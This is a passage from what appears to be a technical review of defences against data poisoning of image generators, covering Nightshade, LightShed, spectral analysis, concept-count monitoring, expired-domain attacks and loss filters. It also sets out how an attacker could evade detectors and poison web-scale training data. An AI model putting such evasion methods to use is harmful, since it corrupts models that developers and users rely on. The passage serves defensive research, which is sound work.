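GPT-4o did better when the researchers showed it several pictures together and asked about the whole set. Once it noticed the logo in one picture, it consistently found the logo in later ones. Combining four pictures into one image also helped, but GPT-4o still missed some poisons. The researchers gave only examples of this, not a detection rate, and noted that long inputs require a lot of computing.

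Even a stronger model can still miss attacks when it judges pictures one at a time. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), GPT-5.4 captioned 180 pictures made to mislead systems that look up images, and a check of the captions blocked 22.8% of the pictures. The same check blocked every picture from an older attack that relied on inserting instructions as text. The check works when the caption reveals the attack, but a caption may not reveal a subtle logo or a Nightshade perturbation.

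Li and colleagues' detector examines many pairs together using less compute. It finds the pictures most similar to a given one and measures how well its caption fits their captions. It also looks for phrases that recur across the dataset and checks whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean pairs, but none of these tests involved an image generator. It would probably miss a logo that no caption mentions. It may also miss a dog picture poisoned with Nightshade, because the most similar pictures by ordinary image features are other dogs with captions about dogs.

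Recaptioning might weaken the logo attack. The KAIST group found that a generator tends to reproduce a repeated object when the captions don't mention it. After training on pictures of a toy that the captions didn't mention, the model drew the toy in every test picture, even for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". If a detailed captioner wrote "a backpack with a small red logo", the generator could associate the logo with those words instead of with backpacks in general. The group did not test this defense, which depends on the captioner noticing a small logo.

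## Can the perturbation be detected in the image itself?

The checks described so far depend largely on what a picture seems to show. A detector can instead look for the traces a known poisoning tool leaves in the pixels, much as antivirus software looks for known malicious code. A caption that matches the picture does not hide the poison from this kind of detector. The best-known one caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures in its developers' tests and flagged no clean ones. But it was trained on the output of public tools, and an attacker may use a different one.

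### Fine and coarse detail

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats over a given distance. A clear sky that fades slowly from pale to dark blue has a low spatial frequency, while fur and film grain vary from one pixel to the next. The standard tool for separating the two is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which describes a greyscale picture as a sum of wave patterns. For a picture of width W and height H with brightness g(x, y),

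F(u, v) = Σ g(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H))

where the sum runs over all pixels. The size of F(u, v) gives the strength of the wave that repeats u times across the picture and v times down it. These strengths together form the picture's spectrum. Researchers usually display it with the coarsest patterns in the centre and the finest at the edges.

Suppose someone adds faint vertical stripes to a 512 by 512 pixel picture. The stripes repeat every 4 pixels and change the brightness by at most 2 of the 255 levels, so they are hard to see. They repeat 128 times across the picture, which adds two sharp points to the spectrum, at u = 128 and u = −128, each with a size of 2 × 512 × 512 / 2 = 262,144. Random noise of the same overall strength spreads across the whole spectrum, with a typical size of only about 724 at any one point, so a regular pattern is much easier to find than random noise.

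A radial frequency profile reduces the spectrum to a single curve by averaging all the points at the same distance from the centre, r = √(u² + v²). In ordinary pictures the curve falls steadily as frequency increases, and a perturbation that adds fine texture should raise the high-frequency end. However, the averaging discards direction. The two points from the stripes are averaged with about 800 others, so a pattern that is obvious in the full spectrum can almost vanish from the profile.

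### What Nightshade does to the spectrum

Martin and colleagues used both methods to study Glaze and Nightshade. They worked from a pool of 42 pictures, half of them digital illustrations and half renderings of 3D models. For each picture, they computed log(1 + |F|) for the clean and altered versions, then subtracted the clean values from the altered ones. The difference shows which frequencies the tool strengthened or weakened.

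Both tools made changes that were less conspicuous than the stripes. A picture with strong edges has a star-shaped spectrum, and the changes mostly followed the star's existing rays. In a picture of a plain cube, for example, both tools added a little fine detail along the cube's axes and diagonals. When the researchers applied Nightshade and then Glaze, the spectrum became stronger over a wider area but kept the same directions. They describe and illustrate this alignment but don't measure how close it is.

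The results for coarse detail conflict. The map for the cube shows that Glaze and Nightshade both weakened the lowest frequencies, while the radial profiles for the same cube show that both strengthened them. The map and profiles should agree, because the difference between two radial profiles is the map averaged over each ring. The profiles also show that Nightshade raised the highest frequencies more sharply than Glaze did, which is consistent with the faint gains at the edge of the map.

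A second test, meant to show where the perturbation sits, is also hard to interpret. The researchers blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time and measured how much the result differed from the altered picture. But blacking out a bright area changes it far more than any perturbation does, so the test mostly measures brightness. On the cube, it gave almost the same map for every tool, and the researchers acknowledge that lighting dominated the result.

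A curator can't repeat the spectral comparison because it requires the clean original. The altered picture's spectrum is that of a dog photograph with small changes, and the spectra of two clean dog photographs can differ by much more. Clean pictures can also have sharp points in their spectra, for example when they show a brick wall or a woven canvas. The curator can't check a fixed place in the spectrum either, because the changes depend on the content of each picture.

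Some detectors work without the original image, using summary measurements instead. *FeatureLens* (2025) compares the energy in the low, middle and high bands of the spectrum, as part of a set of 51 measurements that also cover edges and texture. It looks for images altered to fool a trained classifier, which tend to have extra energy at high frequencies. Nightshade also adds energy at the highest frequencies, so such measurements could help detect it too. However, a sharp photograph of a long-haired dog also has a lot of fine detail, so these measurements could flag clean images by mistake.

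### How LightShed learns the trace

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, found a way around the missing original. Anyone who can run Nightshade can make matched pairs of clean and altered pictures, and subtracting one from the other gives the perturbation. A network can learn from such examples what the tool's perturbations look like, then search for them in pictures whose originals it has never seen. The detector works as follows:

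1. The researchers use public tools to generate poisoned examples.
2. They train an autoencoder to output the perturbation rather than the picture. The encoder learns to suppress the subject, and the decoder reconstructs the perturbation.
3. For each new picture, the detector calculates the entropy of this output.
4. It flags the picture if the entropy is above a threshold.

The reconstruction check described earlier uses the generator's autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce the whole picture, whereas LightShed's autoencoder should output almost nothing for a clean picture.

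If p_i is the share of the output's values that equal i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

A blank output has an entropy of 0. Changing 0.5% of its values to a single other value raises the entropy to 0.045, and changing 1% raises it to 0.081. Martin and colleagues give LightShed's default threshold as about 0.07, so a small mark on an otherwise blank output can be enough to flag a picture.

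The detector's output has higher entropy for a poisoned picture than for a clean one, where it is nearly blank. Martin and colleagues call the perturbations themselves "low-entropy" because they are more regular than the pictures they alter, which helps a network learn them.

### How well it works

On Nightshade, Foerster and colleagues report that the detector had a recall of 99.98% and flagged no clean pictures. That recall requires at least 4,000 poisoned test pictures, since one miss among fewer would give a lower figure. A detector with that recall would usually miss none of 300 poisons, while the CLIP filter missed more than half.

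The false-positive rate is harder to estimate. If the researchers had tested 4,000 clean pictures and flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, which would matter in a dataset of billions.

These results apply to pictures that the detector's developers made with known tools. They are strong evidence that a trainer can find images made with the public Nightshade app, which is probably what most artists use. They are weaker evidence that a trainer can find images made by someone who writes a private version to avoid detection.

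### What the detector responds to

Martin and colleagues also examined LightShed's internal features. They made four versions of each of nine pictures: clean, altered with Glaze, altered with Nightshade, and altered with Nightshade and then Glaze. The 36 images grouped mainly by subject. Within each subject, the picture altered with both tools lay close to the Glaze version, so the tool applied last largely determined a picture's position within its group.

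This grouping helps explain how LightShed can succeed where a general outlier detector would struggle. A poisoned picture of a room remains close to the clean picture of the same room and far from a picture of a tent. An outlier detector that isn't trained to find the small difference between the two room pictures would mostly respond to the subject, whereas LightShed has learned that difference from examples. The second and third layers of its encoder responded most strongly to altered pictures, and a small number of channels accounted for most of that response. Nine subjects are too few to show whether those channels are equally reliable across the variety of a web dataset.

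In another experiment, the group added artificial perturbations to one clean picture. They made 288 versions by combining six kinds of noise, six masks that determined where the noise appeared, and eight strengths. The table shows how many LightShed flagged.

| Noise added to the picture | Average entropy of LightShed's output | Versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.418 | 37 of 48 |
| Random, enlarged twofold | 0.164 | 20 of 48 |
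| Random, enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0 of 48 |
| Taken from Glaze | 0.908 | 24 of 48 |
| Taken from Nightshade | 1.271 | 45 of 48 |
| Taken from Nightshade followed by Glaze | 2.460 | 48 of 48 |

The paper reports a detection rate of 93.8% for Nightshade, but this doesn't measure LightShed's recall on real poisons. The masks weakened or removed parts of the perturbation, so most of these versions differ from anything the app would produce. The result is therefore compatible with the 99.98% that Foerster and colleagues found.

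The first row is more worrying for a curator because LightShed flagged ordinary random noise, which poisons nothing, in more than three quarters of the versions. Photographs taken in poor light and scans of old film contain similar noise. Foerster and colleagues had no false positives, perhaps because few of their clean pictures were this noisy or because natural grain is different enough that the network does not flag it. Running the detector on a collection of grainy photographs would be an easy way to find out.

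Detection also depended on the perturbation's strength. LightShed flagged 11 of 36 versions at the weakest setting, 26 at medium strength, and 24 at each of the two strongest settings. The researchers suggest that very heavy noise starts to look like artistic texture, but a difference of two versions is too small to support that. The low detection rate at the weakest setting is a more serious weakness, since an attacker can make each perturbation fainter.

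### Tools the detector has not seen

Foerster and colleagues write that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise poisoned images from different tools. This means a curator does not have to run a separate detector for each tool. The project's website specifies that LightShed detects "known poisoning techniques". Similarly, *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes LightShed as learning patterns specific to each scheme from tools available to the defender.

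Research on attacks against classifiers suggests that such detectors transfer well between closely related attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on all of them. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for clean and altered pictures, then averages the two results.

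| Attack used for training | Attack used for testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Other attacks that use the classifier's gradients | 99.3% on average |
| TIFGSM | TIPIM | 98.1% |
| BIM | TIPIM | 89.0% |
| FGSM | TIPIM | 84.4% |

FGSM makes one small change to every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. BIM repeats that step several times, so, unsurprisingly, a detector trained on one recognises the other. TIPIM works differently, and detectors trained on the simplest attacks recognised it less well.

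A private version of Nightshade would probably closely resemble the public one. The attacker could use a different image encoder, choose other anchor images or set a different limit on visible change, but the search would still push a photograph's features towards those of another concept in many small steps. A defender who knows the published method can generate examples with a range of encoders and limits, and train a detector on them. I expect this would catch many private versions, though none of the experiments above tests it.

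Detection is harder when the attacker sets out to evade LightShed. Nightshade's search already balances two goals, and the attacker could add a third that keeps the entropy of LightShed's output below the threshold. LightShed's developers slow this down by sharing their code only by email request and only for research. But the poisoning tools are public, so the attacker can train a substitute the same way the developers trained the original. The extra goal might weaken the poison, as happened when attackers tried to pass the reconstruction check, or it might have very little effect. Measuring how much the poison weakens would show much more about LightShed's value against a determined attacker than another test on the standard app.

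In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma tried a simpler kind of evasion. They designed noise that adapts to the picture, with finer noise in busy areas such as foliage and smoother noise in flat areas such as sky. They also varied the noise at random between pictures so that a detector would find fewer regularities. LightShed detected this noise at a rate between its rates for Glaze and Nightshade, so blending in with the texture was not enough to evade it. However, the noise was only a probe, which was not optimised against LightShed and had no poisoning effect to preserve.

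### Compression, resizing and texture

Pictures on the web rarely keep their original pixels. Many sites shrink uploads and save them as JPEGs, and training pipelines then resize them again. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds the waves' strengths. It rounds the finest waves most coarsely, so faint, fine patterns are lost first.

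Resizing has a sharper limit, because a grid of pixels can't hold a pattern that repeats more often than every 2 pixels. If a site halves the width of a picture, any pattern that repeated more often than every 4 pixels is lost or distorted. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to the 208 pixels of JoyAI-Image's first training stage keeps only patterns that repeated every 10 pixels or more, approximately.

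Martin and colleagues kept all images at one resolution and didn't compress them after altering them, so their findings describe fresh output from the tools. They report that LightShed still works after moderate processing. A curator could improve the odds of detection by compressing and shrinking the detector's training examples as websites do. But attackers can prepare for the same changes, as Wu and colleagues showed with adaptive perturbations against captioners that survived JPEG compression almost intact.

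If resizing erases the trace, it may also make the poison ineffective, but the features LightShed uses to detect a perturbation may not be the ones that mislead the generator. It therefore makes sense to run the detector on both the downloaded file, where the trace is strongest, and the resized copy used to train the generator.

Martin and colleagues note in their review of earlier work on removing perturbations that heavily textured or noisy art hides them better, while flat colours make them easier to separate from the picture. An attacker could therefore choose a picture of a shaggy dog on gravel over one of a smooth-coated dog on a plain sofa. A curator who lowers the detection threshold to catch such pictures risks flagging clean ones with a similar texture, and would remove oil paintings and pencil drawings more often than flat illustrations.

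### Could a poison hide at low frequencies?

In the noise experiment, LightShed did worst on random noise enlarged fourfold, flagging none of the 48 versions. Enlarging turns single specks into soft blotches, which moves the noise to lower spatial frequencies. Martin and colleagues attribute the missed detections to LightShed's training, since such noise looks unlike anything Glaze or Nightshade produces. An attacker might therefore try to build a poison from smooth changes, which would also survive resizing better.

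A method for marking datasets shows that faint, smooth signals can at least influence a generator. Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, wanted to let the owner of a picture collection find out whether someone had trained on it. The owner chooses one secret picture, the canary, and blends a little of it into every picture in the collection. If X is the spectrum of an original and V that of the canary, the marked picture has the spectrum

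X + α · M · (V − X), with M = exp(−r² / 2c²)

Here r is the frequency in repeats per pixel, α is the overall strength and c sets how quickly the mark fades as the frequency rises. With the default values of α = 0.02 and c = 0.2, the method replaces 2% of the spectrum at the lowest frequencies, 1.2% for patterns that repeat every 5 pixels and less than 0.1% for those that repeat every 2 pixels. The average LPIPS difference from the original is 0.022, less than a third of the limit that Shan and colleagues set for Nightshade.

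The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five marked collections, including medical and satellite images. A small network then detected the mark in 92.4% of the resulting models' pictures, with a false-positive rate of 1% on pictures from models trained on clean data. A mark of equal energy in the middle or high frequencies carried over less reliably.

They also tested two generators on a collection of Pokémon pictures, with the training data either unchanged or processed in one of three ways. Recognition averaged 91.1% over these eight set-ups. The mark survived when the training pictures were recaptioned, and even when a diffusion model redrew them. Recognition was lowest, at 65.9%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with augmented training pictures. The most effective way of removing the mark also made the generated pictures considerably worse.

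A canary, however, only gives everything the model draws a faint common tint, whereas a poison has to change what a word means. The owner also marks the whole collection by default, while a poisoner has to succeed with a small share of the pictures. Nightshade needs to move each photograph's features towards another concept, and smooth changes may become visible before they move the features far enough. Ho and colleagues' results make a low-frequency poison worth testing, but they don't show that one would work.

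A curator would also have trouble copying their detector, which learns from originals and marked copies that only the owner has. Averaging might help detect a mark that every picture shares, because the differing subjects largely cancel out while the mark remains. If the pictures vary about as much as the canary's own strength, the random variation in an average of 10,000 pictures is about 1% of that strength, compared with 2% for the mark. The curator would still need to know what the average of the clean collection should look like. Averaging would achieve little against Nightshade, which fits a separate perturbation to each photograph.

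### New versions of the tools

Nightshade's developers say on their website, as quoted by The American Genius, that the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time" but can evolve to keep up with countermeasures. They have already updated their other tool, Glaze. Version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 has since followed, according to Glaze's page *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. Each update could lower the recall of a detector trained on the previous version, at least until the detector's developers generate new examples.

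Timing favours the detector, though. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* points out that people who protect a picture have to commit to one method before they release it. An artist can't update copies that scrapers have already collected, so new versions of Nightshade protect only new uploads. A trainer can scan a stored dataset again whenever a better detector appears.

Whether detection defeats a poison also depends on the poisoner's aim. If a company detects the poison and deletes the picture, an artist who wants to stay out of the training data has succeeded, but someone who wants to damage the generator has failed. The artist loses only if the company cleans the picture and trains on it anyway, which LightShed makes possible by subtracting its reconstruction of the perturbation. A company may not need to identify the tool first, since *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026)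 reports that general-purpose image models can remove such perturbations. In a University of Cambridge press release, Foerster said that artists need to know they are still at risk, and that the work on LightShed should encourage better protection.

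## Do concept counts or image sources reveal a poisoning campaign?

An attack on one concept needs many pictures of it, so it may leave a trace in the dataset even when each picture passes inspection. A curator can count how often each concept appears in successive crawls and investigate any sudden increase. The Nightshade paper calls this frequency analysis, meaning how often a concept occurs in the captions, not the spectrum of an image. A curator can also check where the pictures come from and whether the files have changed since they were indexed.

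### The test on LAION

Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION and counted the concepts in each. Over 19% of concepts differed in count by more than 30% between the samples. Yet for over 91% of the attacked concepts, adding 300 poisons changed the count by less than 30%. Investigating every change above 30% would therefore raise many false alarms and miss most of these attacks.

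The false alarms are expected from random sampling. If a concept appears n times in an average sample, its counts in two samples typically differ by about √(2n), the standard deviation of the difference. That is 20, or 10%, for a concept that appears 200 times, and about 6, or 32%, for one that appears 20 times.

| Average count | Typical difference between samples | Chance of a difference above 30% | Rise caused by 300 poisons |
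|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 (32%) | About 30% | 1,500% |
| 50 | 10 (20%) | About 12% | 600% |
| 200 | 20 (10%) | About 0.3% | 150% |
| 1,000 | 45 (4.5%) | Almost none | 30% |
| 2,260 | 67 (3%) | Almost none | 13% |

The test's two results therefore concern different concepts. Large chance differences occur among rare concepts, where 300 poisons would multiply the count. Those poisons can stay below 30% only for concepts with more than 1,000 pictures, where chance differences are small.

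A fixed percentage is therefore a poor threshold. A better rule would compare each rise with the typical difference for a concept of that size. The training data for Shan and colleagues' small model had an average of 2,260 related pictures per concept, so adding 300 poisons would raise the count by 4.5 times the typical difference, which is too much for sampling noise alone to hide.

### Large crawls and small updates

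The next table applies this rule to the 2% dose from the same experiments, assuming that two crawls behave like random samples of an unchanging web.

| Pictures of the concept | Poisons at 2% | Typical difference | Poisons divided by typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 72,000 ("alien") | 1,440 | 379 | 3.8 |
| 600,000 ("dog") | 12,000 | 1,095 | 11 |

Common concepts are easier to protect by this measure, because the dose grows faster than sampling noise as a concept becomes more common. Rare concepts are also harder to protect because a curator has to watch so many concepts at once. The pipeline in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* sorts pictures under more than 280,000 tags. If a curator investigates every tag that rises by three typical differences, chance alone produces about 380 false alarms per crawl. Raising the threshold to 4.5 typical differences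 leaves about one false alarm but misses the attack on "alien".

Counting works much better on a small update to a finished model. A random update of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 with "dog" in the caption. The curator knows the usual share from earlier data and can expect the count to vary by only about 10. Adding 100 poisons would double the count. For "alien" and related words, it would rise from about 12 to 112. The 100-poison attack would therefore stand out in the setting where Shan and colleagues measured it.

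A surge shows where to run a more compute-intensive detector, though it doesn't identify the poisons. The detector in the earlier example, with a 1% false-positive rate, flagged 1,000 clean pictures in an update of this size. Run on the 200 dog pictures alone, it would catch the same 80 poisons and wrongly flag only one picture.

An attacker can respond by spreading the captions over "dog", "puppy" and "husky", since damage to one word carries over to related ones. The curator would then have to add up the counts of related words. This is easy because the 280,000 tags belong to a hierarchy with 331 categories one level up, but a hundred extra dog images could go unnoticed in a category that covers many kinds of animal.

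### News and fashion

Web content changes between crawls, and this is a bigger obstacle than sampling noise. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 by the month in which Common Crawl first recorded them. Pictures related to COVID-19 appeared for the first time during this period, and pictures of masks shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones. A count of the word "mask" would not reveal the shift in masks.

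The group also matched captions to nouns and compared the mix of nouns over time. For this they used the total variation distance,

TV = ½ · Σ |p_i − q_i|

where p_i and q_i are the shares of noun i in two periods. The distance from the first period grew as time passed. It sums up the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show how much a typical concept moves in a year. But a 2% rise is a small change for any subject that people talk about. A popular film about aliens could easily cause it.

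The collection also varies in size by year, with 2.02 billion pairs from 2019, 1.78 billion from 2020, 2.04 billion from 2021 and 1.44 billion from 2022, so a curator has to compare each concept's share of the pairs rather than its raw count. Filters can distort these shares. Garg and colleagues found that a filter based on CLIP kept proportionally more old pictures than new ones. If a curator changes the filter between crawls, a concept's share may jump in the filtered data without having jumped on the web.

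Fashion has a slower effect. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) shows how Flickr pictures of computers, cameras and cosplay changed between 2004 and 2014. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) estimates such trends from the pictures instead of the captions, by splitting CLIP features into weights for concepts such as "convertible" and "yellow". On photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights generally followed each concept's true share and showed a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

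Counting a concept's captions and images separately could expose mismatched-caption poisons. If captions about dogs surge but pictures of dogs do not, some of the captions are wrong. Nightshade poisons targeting dogs should raise both counts, because their pictures do show dogs and CLIP mostly recognises them.

### Counts that pipelines already keep

Many developers already have the numbers for such a test, since they count concepts to balance their data. They would need to look for surges before balancing, because balancing can hide them. *WeLM-Image* fills a quota for each concept, so the final count stays much the same however many new pictures arrive. *JoyAI-Image* thins out categories of 100,000 pictures or more, the largest most strongly, which would also shrink a surge.

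A curator can also combine phrase counts with other signals, as Li and colleagues do in their detector for attacks on CLIP and vision-language models. At a cutoff that discarded 5% of clean pairs, phrase frequency alone caught every poison from one backdoor attack and 58% from another. But when the first attack alternated between two wordings, the full detector's recall fell from 100% to 13%. Nightshade draws its captions from a large pool of ordinary ones, so they may share little beyond the word "dog".

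The detector also raised false alarms on poison-free data, removing 5–10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a dataset that mixed several sources. Harmless differences between sources can evidently look like an attack, and a web crawl mixes millions of sources.

### Many pictures from one source

If 1,440 new pictures of aliens all come from one domain or account, a curator has reason to look closer, but harmless sources such as a film studio's website or a costume shop can produce the same pattern. Attacks on an artist's style are even harder to identify by source, because most pictures in that style may come from the artist's own portfolio whether or not the artist has altered them.

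Limiting the number of pictures of a concept per source would at least make attacks take more work. With a limit of 10 per account, the attacker would need 144 accounts for those 1,440 poisons. But the limit would also remove many clean pictures from large portfolios, and it would do little against many artists who each protect a few pictures with Nightshade.

Later work on language models shows why a site's reputation is weak evidence about everything on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments on sites they don't own. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. In a simulation, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through a standard pipeline. Text extraction kept 72% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those survived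 the filters, which included blocklists of web addresses. Multiplied together, the three rates imply that poisoned comments would survive on 0.13% of all pages.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data has to try to comment on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Their figures are for text, and not every comment form accepts pictures. Source-based image filters have the same weakness, though, because a filter that approves a forum or photo-sharing site also accepts whatever strangers upload there.

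Near-duplicates are another possible sign of a campaign. If a careless attacker posts the same cat photograph under hundreds of captions about dogs, deduplication will remove most of the copies. Nightshade's anchor images never appear online, so a curator can't search for them directly. But if an attacker used one anchor for every poison, the altered dog images might have unusually similar features in the generator while looking different to a person. Nightshade generates a new anchor for each poison, which should weaken this signal, but some similarity may remain because all the anchors come from the same prompt. A search for groups of images with this pattern would be worth testing.

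Source records are probably most useful once another method has found a poison, because the curator can then examine everything else from the same account together. This suits the set-based filtering that *Silent Branding Attack* recommends against repeated patterns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampered models, also advises organisations to vet their sources and track where their data came from.

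### Pictures that change after indexing

An attacker can also poison a concept without changing its count. Datasets such as LAION are only lists of web addresses and captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone can buy an expired domain on the list and control what its addresses return. An attacker could then serve altered dog pictures at addresses whose captions mention a dog. The captions, and therefore the number that mention dogs, would stay the same.

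In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for at most $60 a year. If the domains were typical, only about 40 of those images would have the word "dog" in their captions, but an attacker can choose domains by their captions. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

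They also checked whether someone had already done this by looking for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In CC3M, they compared how the images looked and found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they counted an image as changed if its CLIP features had a cosine similarity below 0.99 with the original's. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed, about 45% of the dataset. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

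So a changed file is poor evidence of an attack by itself. Looking for a change of owner makes the search manageable, but it helps only against purchased domains. An artist who replaces the pictures in their own portfolio changes the files but not the owner. A perturbation that barely changes an image's CLIP features could also keep it above the 0.99 cutoff.

### What a hash check can prove

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short value computed from the file's exact contents with a function such as SHA-256. Anyone who later downloads a file from the same address computes its hash and discards the file if the result differs from the published one. Six of the datasets they studied, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, have since added hashes, and the group added a checking option to the most popular download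 tool.

The check reliably detects a swapped file, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M's original 2018 download, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, many of which may only have been resized or saved again. A perceptual hash would keep more of them, but it would probably accept a Nightshade copy of the original photograph too, since the two look almost the same.

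Neither kind of hash protects against an artist who posts only the altered version of a picture. If the artist runs a new painting through Nightshade before uploading it, the crawler finds the poisoned file and the maintainer publishes its hash. Every later download matches that hash, but the match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer saw it.

Carlini and colleagues note that general web crawls have no trusted original version, so a company that crawls the web itself has no earlier hash to check a new picture against. They suggest trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This rule would favour stock photographs and news pictures and exclude much original art, which may appear only on the artist's page. An attacker could also still post each poison on several sites.

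Waiting before accepting new material doesn't solve the problem either. The group recommended a delay for Wikipedia so that moderators can undo malicious edits before they enter a snapshot, but moderators would see nothing wrong with a dog picture whose perturbation is invisible.

Old copies of images could be more useful than old hashes. If a company kept the file from an earlier crawl and the same address now returns a picture that looks identical, it can subtract the old file from the new one and examine the difference. The old file serves as the clean original that pixel detectors usually lack. The company would still have to distinguish a perturbation from the effects of resizing and compression, and the method would work only for pictures collected before their owners altered them.

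## Do training loss and gradients give poisons away?

A poison changes what a generator learns, so a trainer might find it by monitoring that learning. The training loss measures how badly the network handles an example, and the gradient shows how the network would change in response. Nightshade's poisons affect both, but too weakly for a trainer to stop the attack this way. Methods that follow the loss through a whole training run have worked much better, but on classifiers rather than image generators.

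### Why a poison should surprise a clean model

During training, a program mixes random noise ε into each picture's clean latent, z_0. At a denoising step t, drawn at random between 0 and T, the result is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t sets how much of the picture remains. It falls from 1 at t = 0, where there is no noise, to 0 at t = T, where there is nothing else. The loss for this example is

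L = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε_θ is again the network's noise estimate and τ(y) the caption's features. One draw of t and ε says little about a picture, so a detector has to average the loss over several.

A Nightshade picture pairs cat-like features in z_0 with a caption about a dog. A clean model conditioned on "dog" will tend to predict a dog, so its estimate should be wrong wherever the features of dogs and cats differ. But the network also takes the noisy latent as input. When there is little noise, the cat-like features are still clear in that latent, and the network can denoise them almost regardless of the caption, so the mismatch may add little to the loss.

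### Nightshade's loss filter

Shan and colleagues computed each example's loss with a clean pretrained model and discarded the examples with the highest values. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the filter caught 47% of the 300 Nightshade poisons, leaving 159, and attack success fell by less than 5 percentage points. The conditions favoured the defender, because the group assumed that the defender knows how the attacker makes poisons and has the model used to make them.

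The CLIP filter had the same recall and false-positive rate as the loss filter. The loss filter's reported precision is higher, at 73% compared with 63%, only because poisons made up a larger share of its test set, about 37%. In an update with 300 poisons and 100,000 clean pictures, the loss filter would flag 141 poisons and 10,000 clean pictures, for a precision of 1.4%.

A trainer could use both filters. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 72% of the poisons and leave 84, while discarding 19% of the clean pictures. On Stable Diffusion XL, 100 poisons gave a success rate of 85%, so 84 would still do serious damage. The errors may not be independent, though, since both filters look for captions that don't fit their pictures.

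Loss also missed most of the poisons in Chang and colleagues' test on Nightshade and in Wu and colleagues' test on adversarial mislabelling.

### Clean pictures with a high loss

Film grain and dense foliage are hard to tell apart from added noise, so pictures containing them can have a high loss even with a perfect caption. Pictures of rare subjects can too, because the model has seen few examples of them, and so can pictures whose web captions are mostly advertising. Shan and colleagues attribute the filter's poor performance to this variety among clean pictures. They expect that removing these pictures would make a generator noticeably worse, because clean outliers help it learn unusual cases, but they did not measure the drop in quality.

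The filter could leave a rare concept almost as easy to poison as before. Suppose the concept has 5,000 clean pictures and the filter discards 40% of them because they are unfamiliar. That leaves 3,000, so at the 2% dose 60 surviving poisons are enough. If 53% of the poisons pass the filter, the attacker has to post 113, compared with 100 without the filter.

A trainer could reduce these false alarms by computing the loss twice with the same noise, once with the caption and once without. Many generators can run without a caption because their developers leave some out during training. Subtracting the two values removes much of the effect of grain and detail, as in this invented example:

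| Picture | Loss with caption | Loss without caption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog photograph | 0.120 | 0.126 | −0.006 |
| Grainy clean dog photograph | 0.200 | 0.206 | −0.006 |
| Poisoned dog photograph | 0.130 | 0.128 | +0.002 |

The plain loss picks out the grainy photograph, while the difference between the loss with and without the caption picks out the poison, because the poison's caption makes the estimate worse. Unhelpful web captions would also give a difference near zero, so the comparison would probably work better after recaptioning. Shan and colleagues tested only the plain loss.

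Both versions need a clean reference model. If earlier poisons have already trained the model to draw cats for "dog", new poisons will have a low loss and clean pictures of dogs will have a high one, so the filter will discard the clean pictures and keep the poisons.

### What a gradient adds

The loss is a single number, while the gradient has one entry for every weight in the network. The gradient points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Two pictures can have the same loss even though training on one would improve how the model draws fur and training on the other would make its dogs look more like cats.

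Shan and colleagues computed the gradients for a dataset with 1% poisons and ran a one-class support vector machine on those gradients. This method needs no labelled poisons. It draws a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever lies outside. It caught less than 32% of the poisons at a 10% false-positive rate. At that detection rate, more than 200 of 300 poisons would remain, and 200 gave the attack a 96% success rate on Stable Diffusion XL.

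Nightshade's design may explain the weak result. Its poisons push the network in a shared direction, but no individual poison's gradient has to be unusual. Suppose each gradient has length 1, with a component of 0.1 in the shared direction and the rest random. Each gradient then has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with that direction. Over 100 poisons, the shared components add up to 10, while the random parts mostly cancel and their sum has a length of only about 10. The total gradient therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the shared direction.

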